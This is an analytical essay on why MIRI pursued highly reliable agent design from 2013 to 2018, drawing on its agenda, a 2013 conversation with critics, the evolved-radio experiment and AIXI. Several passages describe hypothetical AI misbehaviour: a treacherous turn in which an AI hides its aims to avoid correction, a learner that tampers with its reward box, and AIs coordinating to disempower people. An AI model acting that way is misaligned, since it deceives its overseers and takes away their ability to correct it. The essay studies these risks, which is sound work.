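# Why MIRI Worked on Highly Reliable Agent Design: The Reasons It Gave from 2013 to 2018

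## What MIRI proposed and the terms its argument uses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of AI systems smarter than people. According to the EA Forum's entry *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Between 2013 and 2018, most of its research was on highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the study of how to build a system that dependably pursues whatever goals its designers give it. This work was theoretical and covered decision theory, uncertainty about mathematical facts and agents that rewrite their own code. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, count HRAD among the most "controversial and ambitious" approaches to AI safety.

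MIRI gave several different arguments for the programme over those years. It has since also appealed to the danger that an AI system might deceive its makers. It is less clear whether that danger was part of the original case, and finding out requires examining each argument separately.

### The turn of 2013

Until 2012 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, did research, taught rationality and ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University bought the conference that December. The institute told supporters in its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". MIRI (2013) announced its new name on 30 January and said it would have "a singular focus on research", since the Center for Applied Rationality had taken over the rationality work. A month later, MIRI described the change on its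 new website as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

In April, MIRI (2013) published its strategy for the year, which was to do less public outreach and shift its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI, its term for a stably self-improving AI with humane values. MIRI classed the open problems that nobody could yet state precisely, such as how to extrapolate human values, as philosophy problems, and the rest as maths problems. One of the maths problems was the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty that arises when a self-modifying system tries to prove its successor trustworthy.

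MIRI's reasons for preferring maths to more work on strategy were practical. Good strategic research was hard to buy, since few people knew enough to do it and most of the existing analysis had never been written down. MIRI also thought it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory. A well-defined maths problem could interest mathematicians who did not care about MIRI's mission. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft result within hours of its appearing on MIRI's blog. None of these reasons concerns how an AI system might go wrong. The April post argues for maths over essays and assumes that safe AI would need maths of this kind.

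Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, gave fuller reasons on 27 October 2013 in a conversation with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei (who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic). In the transcript that MIRI edited and released, Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI should handle it. He had little hope that it would help to show some results, thirty years later, to an AI project that was about to destroy the world. He thought the project would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start.

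Muehlhauser said he spread his probabilities over more possible developments than Yudkowsky did, so his reasons were more mixed. He too thought nobody else would start the work. He also expected that only people trying to design the systems could answer some strategic questions, such as how much extra work it takes to get past designs that are close to a Friendly AI but would turn out worse than an AI that merely converts everything into paperclips. He thought technical problems attracted stronger thinkers, and he was already drawing some of them into a reading group on the draft of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people. Academics took technical work more seriously, and other groups had by then taken over strategy and community building.

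Yudkowsky's reason depends on the claim that safety has to be built in at the foundations. Most of Muehlhauser's reasons don't depend on that claim, but they would equally support other kinds of technical research that clever people liked doing.

Steinhardt doubted the claim about foundations. He thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a system's construction they can add it, and that building it in from the start takes the least technical work but much more outreach, presumably because someone then has to persuade the builders. This point was awkward for MIRI, which had just cut its outreach. Yudkowsky had already said he was counting on a project whose members were far more worried about safety than those of any existing project, though it would not necessarily be at MIRI. He did not say how such a project would come about. Neither he nor Muehlhauser mentioned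 deceptive AI in giving these opening reasons, although manipulation came up later in the conversation.

### The agenda

MIRI set out the programme in a technical report at the end of 2014. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they named three challenges on the way to one:

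- **Reliable pursuit of goals.** How can people create an agent that will reliably pursue the goals they give it? This is HRAD.
- **Correction of errors.** How can they ensure that the agent helps its programmers improve its design, given that the first version will contain mistakes? The agenda's name for this part is error tolerance, and Soares and Fallenstein assigned to it the incentive a system might have to deceive its operators.
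- **Specification of goals.** How can they state beneficial goals formally, or build a system that learns them?

HRAD has four topics. *Realistic world-models* concerns agents that are part of the world they are trying to understand. In the standard theory of ideal prediction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, the agent is separate from its environment and receives one bit per turn through a channel between them, and it has to predict the next bit. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to formulate the corresponding problem for an agent that its environment contains and computes. They also wanted to know how such an agent could find the objects of its goals in its model of the world. Suppose its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, with diamond defined by an arrangement of atoms, and the best model it discovers is one of quantum physics. The agent then needs a way to identify which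 parts of that model correspond to atoms.

*Decision theory* is the study of what makes an action the best available. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, such as the output of a known program that nobody has run. *Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose exact actions one therefore cannot predict.

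Four of the agenda's six topics belonged to HRAD, and error tolerance and value learning had one each. Soares and Fallenstein said HRAD had more topics because it raised the most questions that researchers could make progress on at the time, so the split is not a ranking of dangers.

MIRI later renamed the agenda. In July 2016, it updated its original announcement, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, to say that the paper would appear as "Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests" in a Springer anthology, *The Technological Singularity*, which came out in 2017. The new title was meant to help distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning, that MIRI planned to pursue in parallel. On its web page of supporting papers, also titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI uses "agent foundations"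 to mean basic conceptual tools. It thought these were the right place to begin because people knew so little about how the eventual systems would work.

The revision changed more than the title. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) moved the criteria for choosing problems from the back of the paper to the front, renamed the third part from "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification", and dropped a closing subsection headed "What If This Work is Irrelevant?" An earlier change had softened one word. In the text that MIRI quoted in its announcement, it is "necessary" to understand in theory why one may be confident that an agent is aligned, but in both editions it is "important". Both editions carry the same number, technical report 2014–8, so a citation to the 2014 agenda can refer to either.

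These are the main texts in which MIRI or its researchers stated their reasons:

- April 2013: the strategy post, on putting mathematics first.
- October 2013: the conversation with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei, which MIRI (2014) published the following January with a summary of the disagreements.
- December 2014: the agenda.
- 2015: supporting papers on each of the agenda's six topics.
- February 2017: Jessica Taylor's account of the "key motivations" for HRAD, which MIRI recommended to readers in MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017).
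- 2017: the revised agenda, as a book chapter.
- 2018: MIRI's account of its research directions, with the new word "deconfusion" for work meant to make a subject possible to think about without talking nonsense.

### Two ways for a tested system to fail

A system can behave well in every test and badly afterwards for two different reasons. *Context disaster* is an undated page on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment. It gives an example of each reason, both involving an imaginary AI whose goal is to produce smiles.

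While this AI is weak, the only way it can make people smile is to do its work well, so its users are happy and its programmers see nothing wrong. As it grows more capable, it gains other options, such as giving people heroin or filling the galaxy with microscopic models of smiling faces. It takes these options because they produce more smiles. The system has hidden nothing and its goal has not changed, but that goal leads to terrible results now that it has more options.

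In the second example, the AI learns about heroin while it is still weak. By then it can predict that its programmers would object and edit its goal, which would mean fewer smiles in the long run. So it gives nobody heroin and behaves as the programmers hope until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

The Arbital page also has a rough formal version, which shows exactly where the two cases differ. *V* stands for people's real values, on a scale where 0 is the outcome of never running the AI, and *U* is the AI's own utility function. At an early time *t*, the AI picks the policy in a narrow set, Π₁, that it expects to score best on *U*. At a later time *u*, it picks from a wider set, Π₂.

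| Whose forecast of *V* | Changed conditions | Treacherous turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The programmers' at *t*, for the policy from Π₁ | above 0 | above 0 |
| The AI's at *t*, for the same policy | above 0 | below 0 |
| The AI's at *u*, for the policy from Π₂ | below 0 | below 0 |

Only the middle row differs. Where conditions change, the programmers and the AI make the same favourable forecast at *t*, so even a perfectly candid system could not have warned anyone of the outcome. In a treacherous turn, the AI knows something the programmers do not, and its good behaviour keeps them from finding out.

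Arbital calls both cases "context change", type 1 and type 2. Reserving that term for the failure without deceit is less confusing, because much of the argument depends on telling the two apart. Arbital has another class, "revving into the red", for systems that go wrong in some other way when they think harder. In one of its examples, an AI's decision theory leaves it open to blackmail, and the AI behaves well only until it is clever enough to imagine distant superintelligences that might blackmail it. The flaw is in its decision theory, a core HRAD topic, and the AI never conceals anything from its programmers.

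### What depends on the difference

To find out which of MIRI's reasons for HRAD needed the second kind of failure, one can remove from each argument the premise that a system might mislead its makers and check whether the conclusion still follows. An argument that mentions deception can easily hold up without it if deception is only one of several examples.

The single-shot framing here means the view that alignment has to succeed on the first critical attempt, because a failure there leaves nobody able to correct it. Yudkowsky was already talking about getting things right "on the first shot" in October 2013. One reason he had then was that he expected a fast, local takeoff, or "Foom", in which one AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind. He said he would be much more optimistic if he expected a series of gradually larger AI disasters that people could plot on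 a chart, but he did not expect one. A jump that sudden would give people no useful practice beforehand, even if the AI were honest.

Without the sudden jump, the framing needs some other support, because weaker systems come first and many people use them. When some of them fail under new conditions, the damage is visible and people survive it, so they can fix the fault and learn something about the next system. But MIRI's researchers did not give up the framing. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, still held that parts of a system's design will rest on a theory of how minds work, and that this theory has to be right the first time people try it for real with high stakes.

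In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Carlsmith (2024) examines what such a view requires. He ties the "first critical try" to the first moment at which AI could disempower humanity if it tried. He does not think it obvious that any single AI will ever be in that position, and he thinks people should work to prevent it. A group of AIs that could do it by coordinating seems to him much harder to avoid, so there probably is a first critical try even without a fast, local takeoff. That alone need not be alarming, because people have got difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by learning enough beforehand in settings where mistakes did less harm. Carlsmith singles out as particularly important the more worrying claim that people cannot learn enough about an AI's motives this way. For example, the AIs may be actively working against the attempt.

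Here deception can support the argument as takeoff speed did in 2013. Changed conditions can partly support it too, since no test fully reproduces the situation in which an AI could actually win. But when weaker systems fail without deceiving anyone, their failures provide evidence, and each round of deployment adds more. If MIRI's case for HRAD rested only on changed conditions, a gradual takeoff would make it considerably less urgent. A case based on deception would lose much less urgency, because a deceptive system can also show testers what they hope to see in the earlier tests.

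## Why MIRI held that testing would not be enough

The agenda's section on HRAD opens with an argument about testing. Soares and Fallenstein began with an experiment in which a search program solved an electronics problem in a way nobody had foreseen. They concluded that people should understand why a smarter-than-human system works before they rely on it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. A powerful search process finds solutions that its designers did not foresee.
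2. A test environment contains only the features of the world that its designers thought relevant, so some of these solutions will behave differently outside it.
3. A smarter-than-human system could do catastrophic damage if it failed in use, so people cannot release it and learn from its failures.
4. Good test results are therefore not enough. People also need to understand why the system should go on working in conditions they did not test.

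The argument applies equally to a system that cannot know people are testing it, such as the handful of transistors in the agenda's example, because no step assumes that the system might mislead anyone.

MIRI was not against testing. In *MIRI's Approach*, a restatement from 2015, MIRI called extensive testing "essential, but not sufficient".

### The evolved radio

Bird and Layzell reported the experiment in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* at a 2002 conference on evolutionary computation. Paul Layzell wanted a precise oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady frequency, that used no capacitors. Engineers usually set the timing with a capacitor that releases its charge through a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip. Layzell searched for a design with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next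 generation from the better ones.

He ran the search on real hardware. His "evolvable motherboard" was a grid of electronic switches that could connect ten transistors in many different ways. Each candidate design was one setting of the switches. A PC set the switches in under a millisecond and measured the circuit's output, and the score depended only on that output.

In preliminary trials Layzell rewarded only oscillation, and this gave the search nothing to start from, because transistors connected at random almost never oscillate. So he also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was just noise. The score was

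*a* + *k* × (*f*₁ / *f*₂) × (*T* − |*T* − *f*|)

where *a* is the strength of the signal, *f* its average frequency, *T* the target of 25 kHz and *k* a constant. *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over two milliseconds, so their ratio rewards steadiness. The last bracket is largest when the circuit hits the target. A circuit at or below 60 Hz scored only *a*. Layzell chose that limit so that his equipment would not mistake the hum of the British mains, at 50 Hz, for an oscillation.

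Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from PCs in the laboratory, which stayed steady for long enough to earn a good score. The metal tracks on the board served as an aerial. Layzell had excluded one stray signal, the mains hum, but he had not thought of the signals from the computers.

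The real oscillators also had hidden dependencies. Some stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They worked again when the PC set the circuit up again, whether the iron was on or off, but not if it set the switches in a different order. In earlier experiments, the oscilloscope had been part of some circuits, which stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. When he replaced the transistors in a typical oscillator with nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. Bird and Layzell had difficulty working out exactly how these circuits functioned. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find in the real circuit did not oscillate.

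Bird and Layzell regarded the radio as a success. They thought it was only the second device ever to have developed a new sense of its own, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. They argued that this is practically impossible in a simulation, because whoever writes the simulation decides beforehand which signals can affect the circuit. Soares and Fallenstein took the same fact as a warning. A virtual circuit board with only the features that seemed relevant would have no radio waves in it. As MIRI put it in 2015, someone who wanted a circuit that worked on many boards, and who tested candidates on a virtual board like that, would not have noticed the potential for failure. (MIRI also wrote that the evolved circuit avoided the "built-in capacitors". There were none, since doing without them was the aim, but the argument doesn't depend on this.)

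The experiment is good evidence for the first two steps. It is weaker evidence for the conclusion, because Layzell discovered the radios by taking another measurement, without needing a theory. The oscillators that depended on the soldering iron would have made a better example for MIRI. They passed Layzell's test by actually oscillating, as he wanted, but failed when a condition changed that nobody had thought to list. The failure did little harm, and he could set the circuit up again. The agenda's argument needs the third step because surprises like this one are tolerable in a laboratory.

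### What a thousand clean trials prove

Yudkowsky had made a statistical version of the point in the October 2013 conversation. In MIRI's transcript, Steinhardt says that Yudkowsky doesn't seem to trust any statistical guarantee. Yudkowsky replies that he trusts such guarantees "to do what the guarantee actually says" but is suspicious of stretching them further. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel produced no failures, he would trust the next draw to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing. But he considers running an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world to be different, because the last run does not come from the same barrel. He called this difficulty "context changes".

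Laplace's rule of succession treats every possible failure rate as equally likely beforehand. After *n* trials without a failure, it puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1/(*n* + 2). For 1,000 trials this is 1/1,002, just under Yudkowsky's figure. A more cautious tester would use the usual 95% upper bound, which is the failure rate *p* at which 1,000 trials without a failure would still have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

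Now suppose that 5% of the cases in real use are of a kind that never came up in the tests, and the system fails in a fraction *q* of them. The overall failure rate is 0.95*p* + 0.05*q*. The tests limit *p* to about 0.003, but they do not limit *q*. In the worst case, *q* is 1 and the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.003 + 0.05, or about 5.3%. The bound is nearly eighteen times as high as before, although the test results are the same.

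Running more tests of the old kind barely helps:

| Share of real cases of an untested kind | Upper bound after 1,000 clean trials | Upper bound after 1,000,000 clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.3% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

These are worst cases, and people usually know something about *q*. The Arbital page on context disasters grants that draws from one barrel can be informative about another if the two are similar. Nobody expects the electron's mass to have changed on 1 January 2017, for example, although measurements made before that date don't strictly guarantee that it stayed the same. So a critic of testing has to give specific reasons to think the new conditions matter. For a smarter-than-human system, there are some obvious reasons, such as the much wider range of things it could do.

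To get the overall bound below 1% in the example, someone would have to show that *q* is less than about 14%. They might be able to show this from knowledge of how the system works, but not by running more trials of the old kind.

Another remedy is to draw the test cases from real use. About 50 of every 1,000 trials would then be of the missing kind, and 1,000 trials without a failure would bring the bound for the whole mixture back to 0.3%. This is sensible for most products. MIRI's objection to it depends entirely on the stakes, since a failure in real use does real damage. The system would also meet a case of the missing kind soon. If it meets 100 independent cases, each with a 5% chance of being of that kind, the chance of at least one is over 99%.

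### Objections from Steinhardt, Amodei and Karnofsky

Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was imagining systems too crude to be dangerous. He argued that the world is always changing, so an AI that just repeated whatever had worked the last 10,000 times would work poorly and fail long before it became superintelligent. He pointed to the human brain, which can keep working after losing a piece and has no small central part that makes all the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that brains are robust to the kinds of variation they have already met, plus a little extra by accident. He expected many things to change for the first time between subhuman and superhuman intelligence. He also said that a system risked a critical error each time it rewrote its own code.

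They then argued about the AI that makes people smile, an example Arbital also uses. Steinhardt called such an AI "extraordinarily dysfunctional". Amodei said it would need a detailed model of what makes people happy to get them to smile in the first place, so it was strange to give it such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI understood the difference between happiness and a smiling face perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood its goal because they had judged it by the AI's behaviour. He was not afraid that a superintelligence would have false beliefs about the world, because a competent system corrects beliefs that lead to failed predictions. But a wrong goal produces no failed predictions, so nothing prompts the system to correct it.

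Amodei suggested that many of the AIs capable of ending the world might first make some crippling mistake about the world, so that being safe and working would tend to go together. Yudkowsky thought that an AI has to work in order to be safe, but that it could work without being safe. This is also a good answer to Steinhardt, because getting better at dealing with a changing world makes a system's beliefs more robust, but there is no obvious reason why it should bring the system's goals closer to what its makers wanted. Steinhardt and Amodei still found this class of failures implausible, according to the summary of disagreements that MIRI published with the transcript.

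Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers test some parts statistically, prove that others have certain properties, and add spare hardware in case cosmic rays cause faults. He thought a superintelligence would require all of this and much more, and that testing would be less useful than usual because the change of context would be so large. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because Mars rover designers can take advantage of an extremely restrictive environment ("there's not that much stuff" in space), and he didn't think their methods carried over well to more complicated settings. Muehlhauser took this to mean that a superintelligence would need much more work. Steinhardt agreed, but said that part of the extra work was to avoid relying entirely on formal proof.

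Steinhardt's objection is more damaging than Muehlhauser allowed. A proof that a system will behave well in the world has to start from a description of the world, and the people who write that description can leave out the radio waves as easily as the people who design a test. Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He said that first-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, was a bad fit for the environment, and that he wanted to prove things about the system's reasoning instead. One might prove, for example, that it revises its beliefs in approximately the right way whatever it observes. Such a proof would not require a description of the whole world, but it would guarantee much less than a proof of good behaviour.

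Amodei asked whether it would already be unsafe to give a Friendly AI a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex, which Google might sell in ten or twenty years, if nobody could say exactly what went on inside it. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with it, as long as people understood the learning algorithm and the module supplied beliefs rather than decisions. He wanted people to rigorously build the parts that choose what to do, and above all the parts that can change the system itself. He would be much more nervous about an opaque "goop of evolving programs", or about present-day algorithms running on a computer the size of the moon.

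This was a considerable concession, because it means that people can rely on some parts of a system without fully understanding their internals. The case for understanding then applies mainly to the overall design. The argument also depends on systems having such parts. If someone trained a single network from end to end to perceive and act, it might have no separate vision module that people could rely on in this way.

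Yudkowsky used the same distinction against Steinhardt's sliding scale, on which more technical work on safety lets people add safety later. He thought a builder who began with a safe design would find many places in it for parts that nobody fully understood. Someone who began with a large conglomerate of such parts might salvage a few for a Friendly AI, but probably couldn't fit a safe design over the whole. Muehlhauser compared the problem to autopilot software, where the need for guarantees leads engineers to choose a different architecture from the start. Neither showed that safety couldn't be added later, and Yudkowsky said only that he would be "much gloomier" about it.

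Karnofsky questioned the timing. The others seemed to him to assume that people would one day give an AI a goal, tell it to maximise and hope for the best. He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery before then that did not exist in 2013. He agreed that the philosophical problems would need solutions, but thought the right place to work on them was a laboratory where researchers could experiment on an actual AI. According to MIRI's summary, Yudkowsky replied that development might go faster than people would like, and that there might be no time left to use much better tools once they existed. He also doubted that people could build AIs that were both extremely helpful with these problems and safe. His reply returns to the single-shot framing, and Karnofsky's objection to that framing is stronger if dangerous systems arrive gradually.

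### What kind of understanding the argument calls for

The argument shows that test results need support from some knowledge of how a system works and how its new conditions differ from the old ones, but not that this knowledge has to come from decision theory or logic.

Soares and Fallenstein asked for a "formal understanding" with two parts: knowing precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and knowing precisely why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The second part would have to wait until there were practical smarter-than-human systems to study, so they proposed to start on the first. But the second part would do most to limit *q* in the calculation above. Layzell knew precisely what problem he wanted to solve, a steady 25 kHz without capacitors, but he learned nothing about the soldering iron from that. MIRI needed a separate argument that stating the problem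 well is a necessary step towards trusting a practical solution.

The 2013 conversation also covered transparency as a rival source of understanding. Yudkowsky said that the less transparent an AI's internals are, the more can go wrong without its programmers seeing it coming. He said that if Friendly AI turned out much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought. Amodei called this "the linchpin point". Yudkowsky was pessimistic because AI researchers had always looked for algorithms that worked and only afterwards tried to interpret them, and he doubted that effort alone would be enough. Someone more hopeful about transparency could accept everything he said about testing and work on tools for looking inside AI systems. The Arbital page states that it is about judging an AI by its outward behaviour, and that not all of its arguments apply to tests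 of internal properties.

Other people thought the understanding would come from building things. A LessWrong commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines were advanced. The commenter thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

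MIRI's second agenda (Taylor 2016) described eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems and based them on value specification and error tolerance rather than HRAD.

Steinhardt did not dispute the need for reliable systems. According to notes that MIRI (2014) published, he told Muehlhauser the following January that he would argue for AI safety by pointing to the bad results of poor engineering. His argument was that people were relying more and more on autonomous systems, so they had to learn how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Muehlhauser had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs".

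Steinhardt and Yudkowsky wanted different kinds of theory. In MIRI's summary, Steinhardt holds that statistical methods can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches are unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky wants "lawful probabilistic reasoning" and a goal that people can read directly from the system.

In 2015 MIRI used probability theory to illustrate what it thought was still missing from AI. Without probability theory, researchers could probably have gone a long way with neural networks, but they would not have known how to state the assumption that their data are independent draws from the same distribution, or how to prove limits on a system's errors. The example is a good reason to want more theory, but it supports Steinhardt's position at least as much as MIRI's, because statisticians already use probability theory.

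## Why MIRI wanted a solution in principle before a practical one

Soares and Fallenstein proposed starting by stating the problem precisely. Soares defended this order of work in *MIRI's Approach* in July 2015, two months after becoming MIRI's executive director. He said that MIRI found its research problems by asking what people still couldn't solve "even if the challenge were far simpler".

Researchers might imagine, for instance, having unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. If they still couldn't write a program to achieve it, they would be missing an idea that neither faster computers nor a better account of human values would supply. Soares contrasted such cases with problems that people know how to solve in principle but not yet in practice. He thought deep learning was a powerful tool for the practical problems, and that progress on them mostly made AI more capable without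 making it safer.

He said the controversial part was the claim that asking this question is a way to find problems whose solutions will help people build safer AI, whatever its design. MIRI needed that claim because it did not know what the design would be.

### What brute force can do

Soares imagined an indestructible box that outputs a picture and some questions about it, waits for answers, scores them and starts again. People already knew how to write a program that would become very good at answering the questions, given far more computing power than anyone has.

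The method comes from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. The learner treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about what is producing its observations and discards the programs whose output disagrees with what it has seen. Each remaining program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. The learner predicts the next observation by taking a weighted vote of the remaining programs.

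In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent that also acts, which he called AIXI. On each turn it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward. Ignoring the fact that it can adapt its later actions to what it sees, AIXI chooses the plan *a* with the highest value of

*V*(*a*) = Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *R*(*q*, *a*)

The sum covers every program *q* that agrees with the observations so far, *ℓ*(*q*) is the program's length, and *R*(*q*, *a*) is the total reward the program outputs if the agent follows the plan.

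Suppose now that the box is breakable and that only three programs still fit the observations, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. With some invented scores, the calculation is:

| Program | Share of the weight | Score for answering the questions | Score for opening the box and altering it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 bits | 8/11 | 90 | 100 |
| 12 bits | 2/11 | 90 | 100 |
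| 13 bits | 1/11 | 90 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | 90 | 90.9 |

The learner opens the box and makes it give top marks, which is why Soares made his box indestructible. The learner can do this in plain view, without deceiving anyone. In their revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein made the same complaint about Shane Legg and Hutter's "universal measure of intelligence", which rates agents by the reward they can earn across all kinds of environments. They thought the top scorers would probably be agents that seize control of their own observations.

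The formula uses only the reward each program predicts. The learner runs the program and reads off that prediction without knowing how the program arrived at it, so Soares calls the hypotheses "opaque".

### Why it cannot make diamonds

For a task that nobody scores, Soares imagined a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories. Its goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Nobody minds what it takes apart to get the carbon. Roughly, the program has to:

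1. build a model of the world from its observations;
2. predict what would happen under each plan;
3. rank the predicted futures by how much diamond they contain, and carry out the best plan.

Brute force produces models for the first step, but the third step can't use them. The formula now replaces the reward with *D*(*q*, *a*), the amount of diamond in the future that program *q* describes. But *q* outputs only what the machine's sensors would register. Two programs can output identical readings forever even though one tracks atoms and the other tracks quantum fields. The formula doesn't specify where in either program the learner should look for carbon.

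Soares agreed that the problem would be much easier with a reward. A supervisor could press a button whenever the machine did something useful for making diamonds, and the programmers could identify the button's signal by hand. But the machine would then be maximising button presses, and the supervisor would be much less intelligent than the machine. A camera that recognises diamonds has a similar weakness, because a good enough picture of a diamond would also trigger it.

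Soares and Fallenstein called the missing step *ontology identification*. An ontology here is the set of things, such as atoms or fields, that somebody uses to describe the world.

Soares gave an example in June 2015 while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. A system begins with a model of atoms and gets one point per second for every carbon atom with the right bonds. Later it discovers that atoms have nuclei. It should conclude that "carbon" now means an atom with six protons, and perhaps ask its user whether every isotope counts. It should not decide that none of these atoms is "true carbon" and search the whole universe for some.

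People cope with such discoveries. They start with things like rocks, learn that rocks are made of atoms and atoms of smaller particles, and still talk about rocks. Soares wanted to know what kind of algorithm could add levels to a model in this way. MIRI suspected that even a brute-force version of such an algorithm would be easier to scale down to a practical system than Solomonoff's method.

The diamond maker also has to locate itself in its model of the world. AIXI, like Solomonoff's learner, is separate from its environment. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, which takes more computing power than any of those environments could contain. So AIXI can learn that some actions lead to low rewards, but none of its hypotheses include its own computer as an object in the world. This gap is serious for a diamond maker because it might take apart its own computer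 for carbon.

*Naturalized induction* is the agenda's name for the problem of learning about a world from inside it. Soares and Fallenstein broke it into several questions: which environments contain a given algorithm, what it means to prefer the simpler ones, and how to score the agent. Solomonoff had answered the corresponding questions for a learner outside its environment, but his answers don't apply to a learner inside it.

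Soares said in June that in five years he would most like to have a "fully naturalized AIXI", meaning a solid theory of how to build a Friendly AI by brute force.

The example is persuasive about the gap because the goal is so simple and the computer so large that the difficulty can't come from the complexity of human values or the limits of hardware. It is less persuasive about what to do next, because whoever eventually learns to give a machine goals in the world might not do it by repairing AIXI. Soares's reasons for starting with the theory came mostly from history.

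### Chess, probability and computation

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about Maelzel's Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He argued that it was a hoax with a person hidden inside, and he was right. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. He contrasted this with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the one before.

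In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfect chess by building a tree of every possible continuation of the game and working backwards from the endings to find the best move. The full tree is far too large to build, and the chess program Deep Blue did not build it. Soares counted 46 years from Shannon's paper to Deep Blue, which won its first game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match against him in 1997.

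Soares argued that a solution in principle can be useful even if no one runs it. Shannon's solution for chess supplied the concepts of trees and backtracking, which practical chess programs then approximated. Soares and Fallenstein added that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess-playing shortcut without those concepts.

The analogy is a good argument against the idea that one can just keep adding parts until a machine thinks. A person as confused as Poe would not have been ready to write a chess program. The theory has also lasted, since the leading chess engines still search trees.

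But chess has complete rules that fit on a few pages, so a programmer can describe the whole game without leaving out anything a player might exploit. The diamond problem is hard because nobody can describe the world that completely. Shannon's theory showed programmers what a strong chess program would approximate, but they could judge their own program by watching it play. MIRI thought this sort of evidence would not be enough for a superintelligence.

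Soares considered probability theory a particularly good analogy. For hundreds of years, people who tried to formalise uncertainty ran into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov and others gave the subject firm foundations. AI researchers now use probability theory constantly, although nobody tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. In the June session, somebody asked Soares how MIRI could make its work relevant to future developers without concrete feedback. Soares replied that if Kolmogorov had been asked the same question, he would have said he was still trying to formalise what "chance" meant.

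Kolmogorov, however, had many solved problems that any acceptable axioms had to fit. By the time he published his axioms in 1933, insurers and astronomers had been calculating with probabilities for generations, and Bayes's theorem was 170 years old. MIRI had no comparable set of solved problems for testing a theory of superintelligent agents.

Alan Turing and Alonzo Church are a better precedent. They developed the theory of computation in the 1930s, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and it later proved very useful. But they were trying to answer a question in mathematical logic. Their theory describes what machines can compute and offers little help with making a particular machine safe.

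Soares concluded from cases like these that people have a reasonably good record of laying theoretical foundations decades in advance when they put in enough effort. A list of successes can't establish that, because it leaves out everybody who tried and failed. In the more cautious revised agenda, Soares and Fallenstein conceded that practice has often come before theory, and claimed only that "certain theoretical insights" have to come first where mistakes can kill people. On this view, someone still has to show for each topic that a given insight has to come first.

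### How MIRI narrowed the list

Asking what would remain hard in a simpler world turns up a great many problems. The revised agenda has four criteria for choosing among them:

- **Tractable.** Researchers can make progress on the problem now. Most of the work of aligning real systems fails this test, since nobody has a design to work on.
- **Uncrowded.** Few people are working on it, and ordinary AI research may not solve it. Soares and Fallenstein called program verification "absolutely crucial" but left it out because an active community already studied it.
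- **Focused.** A solution would help people design aligned systems in particular, as opposed to intelligent systems in general.
- **Not safely delegable.** People can't leave the problem to AI systems, for instance because a system with reasons to deceive its programmers would be doing the work.

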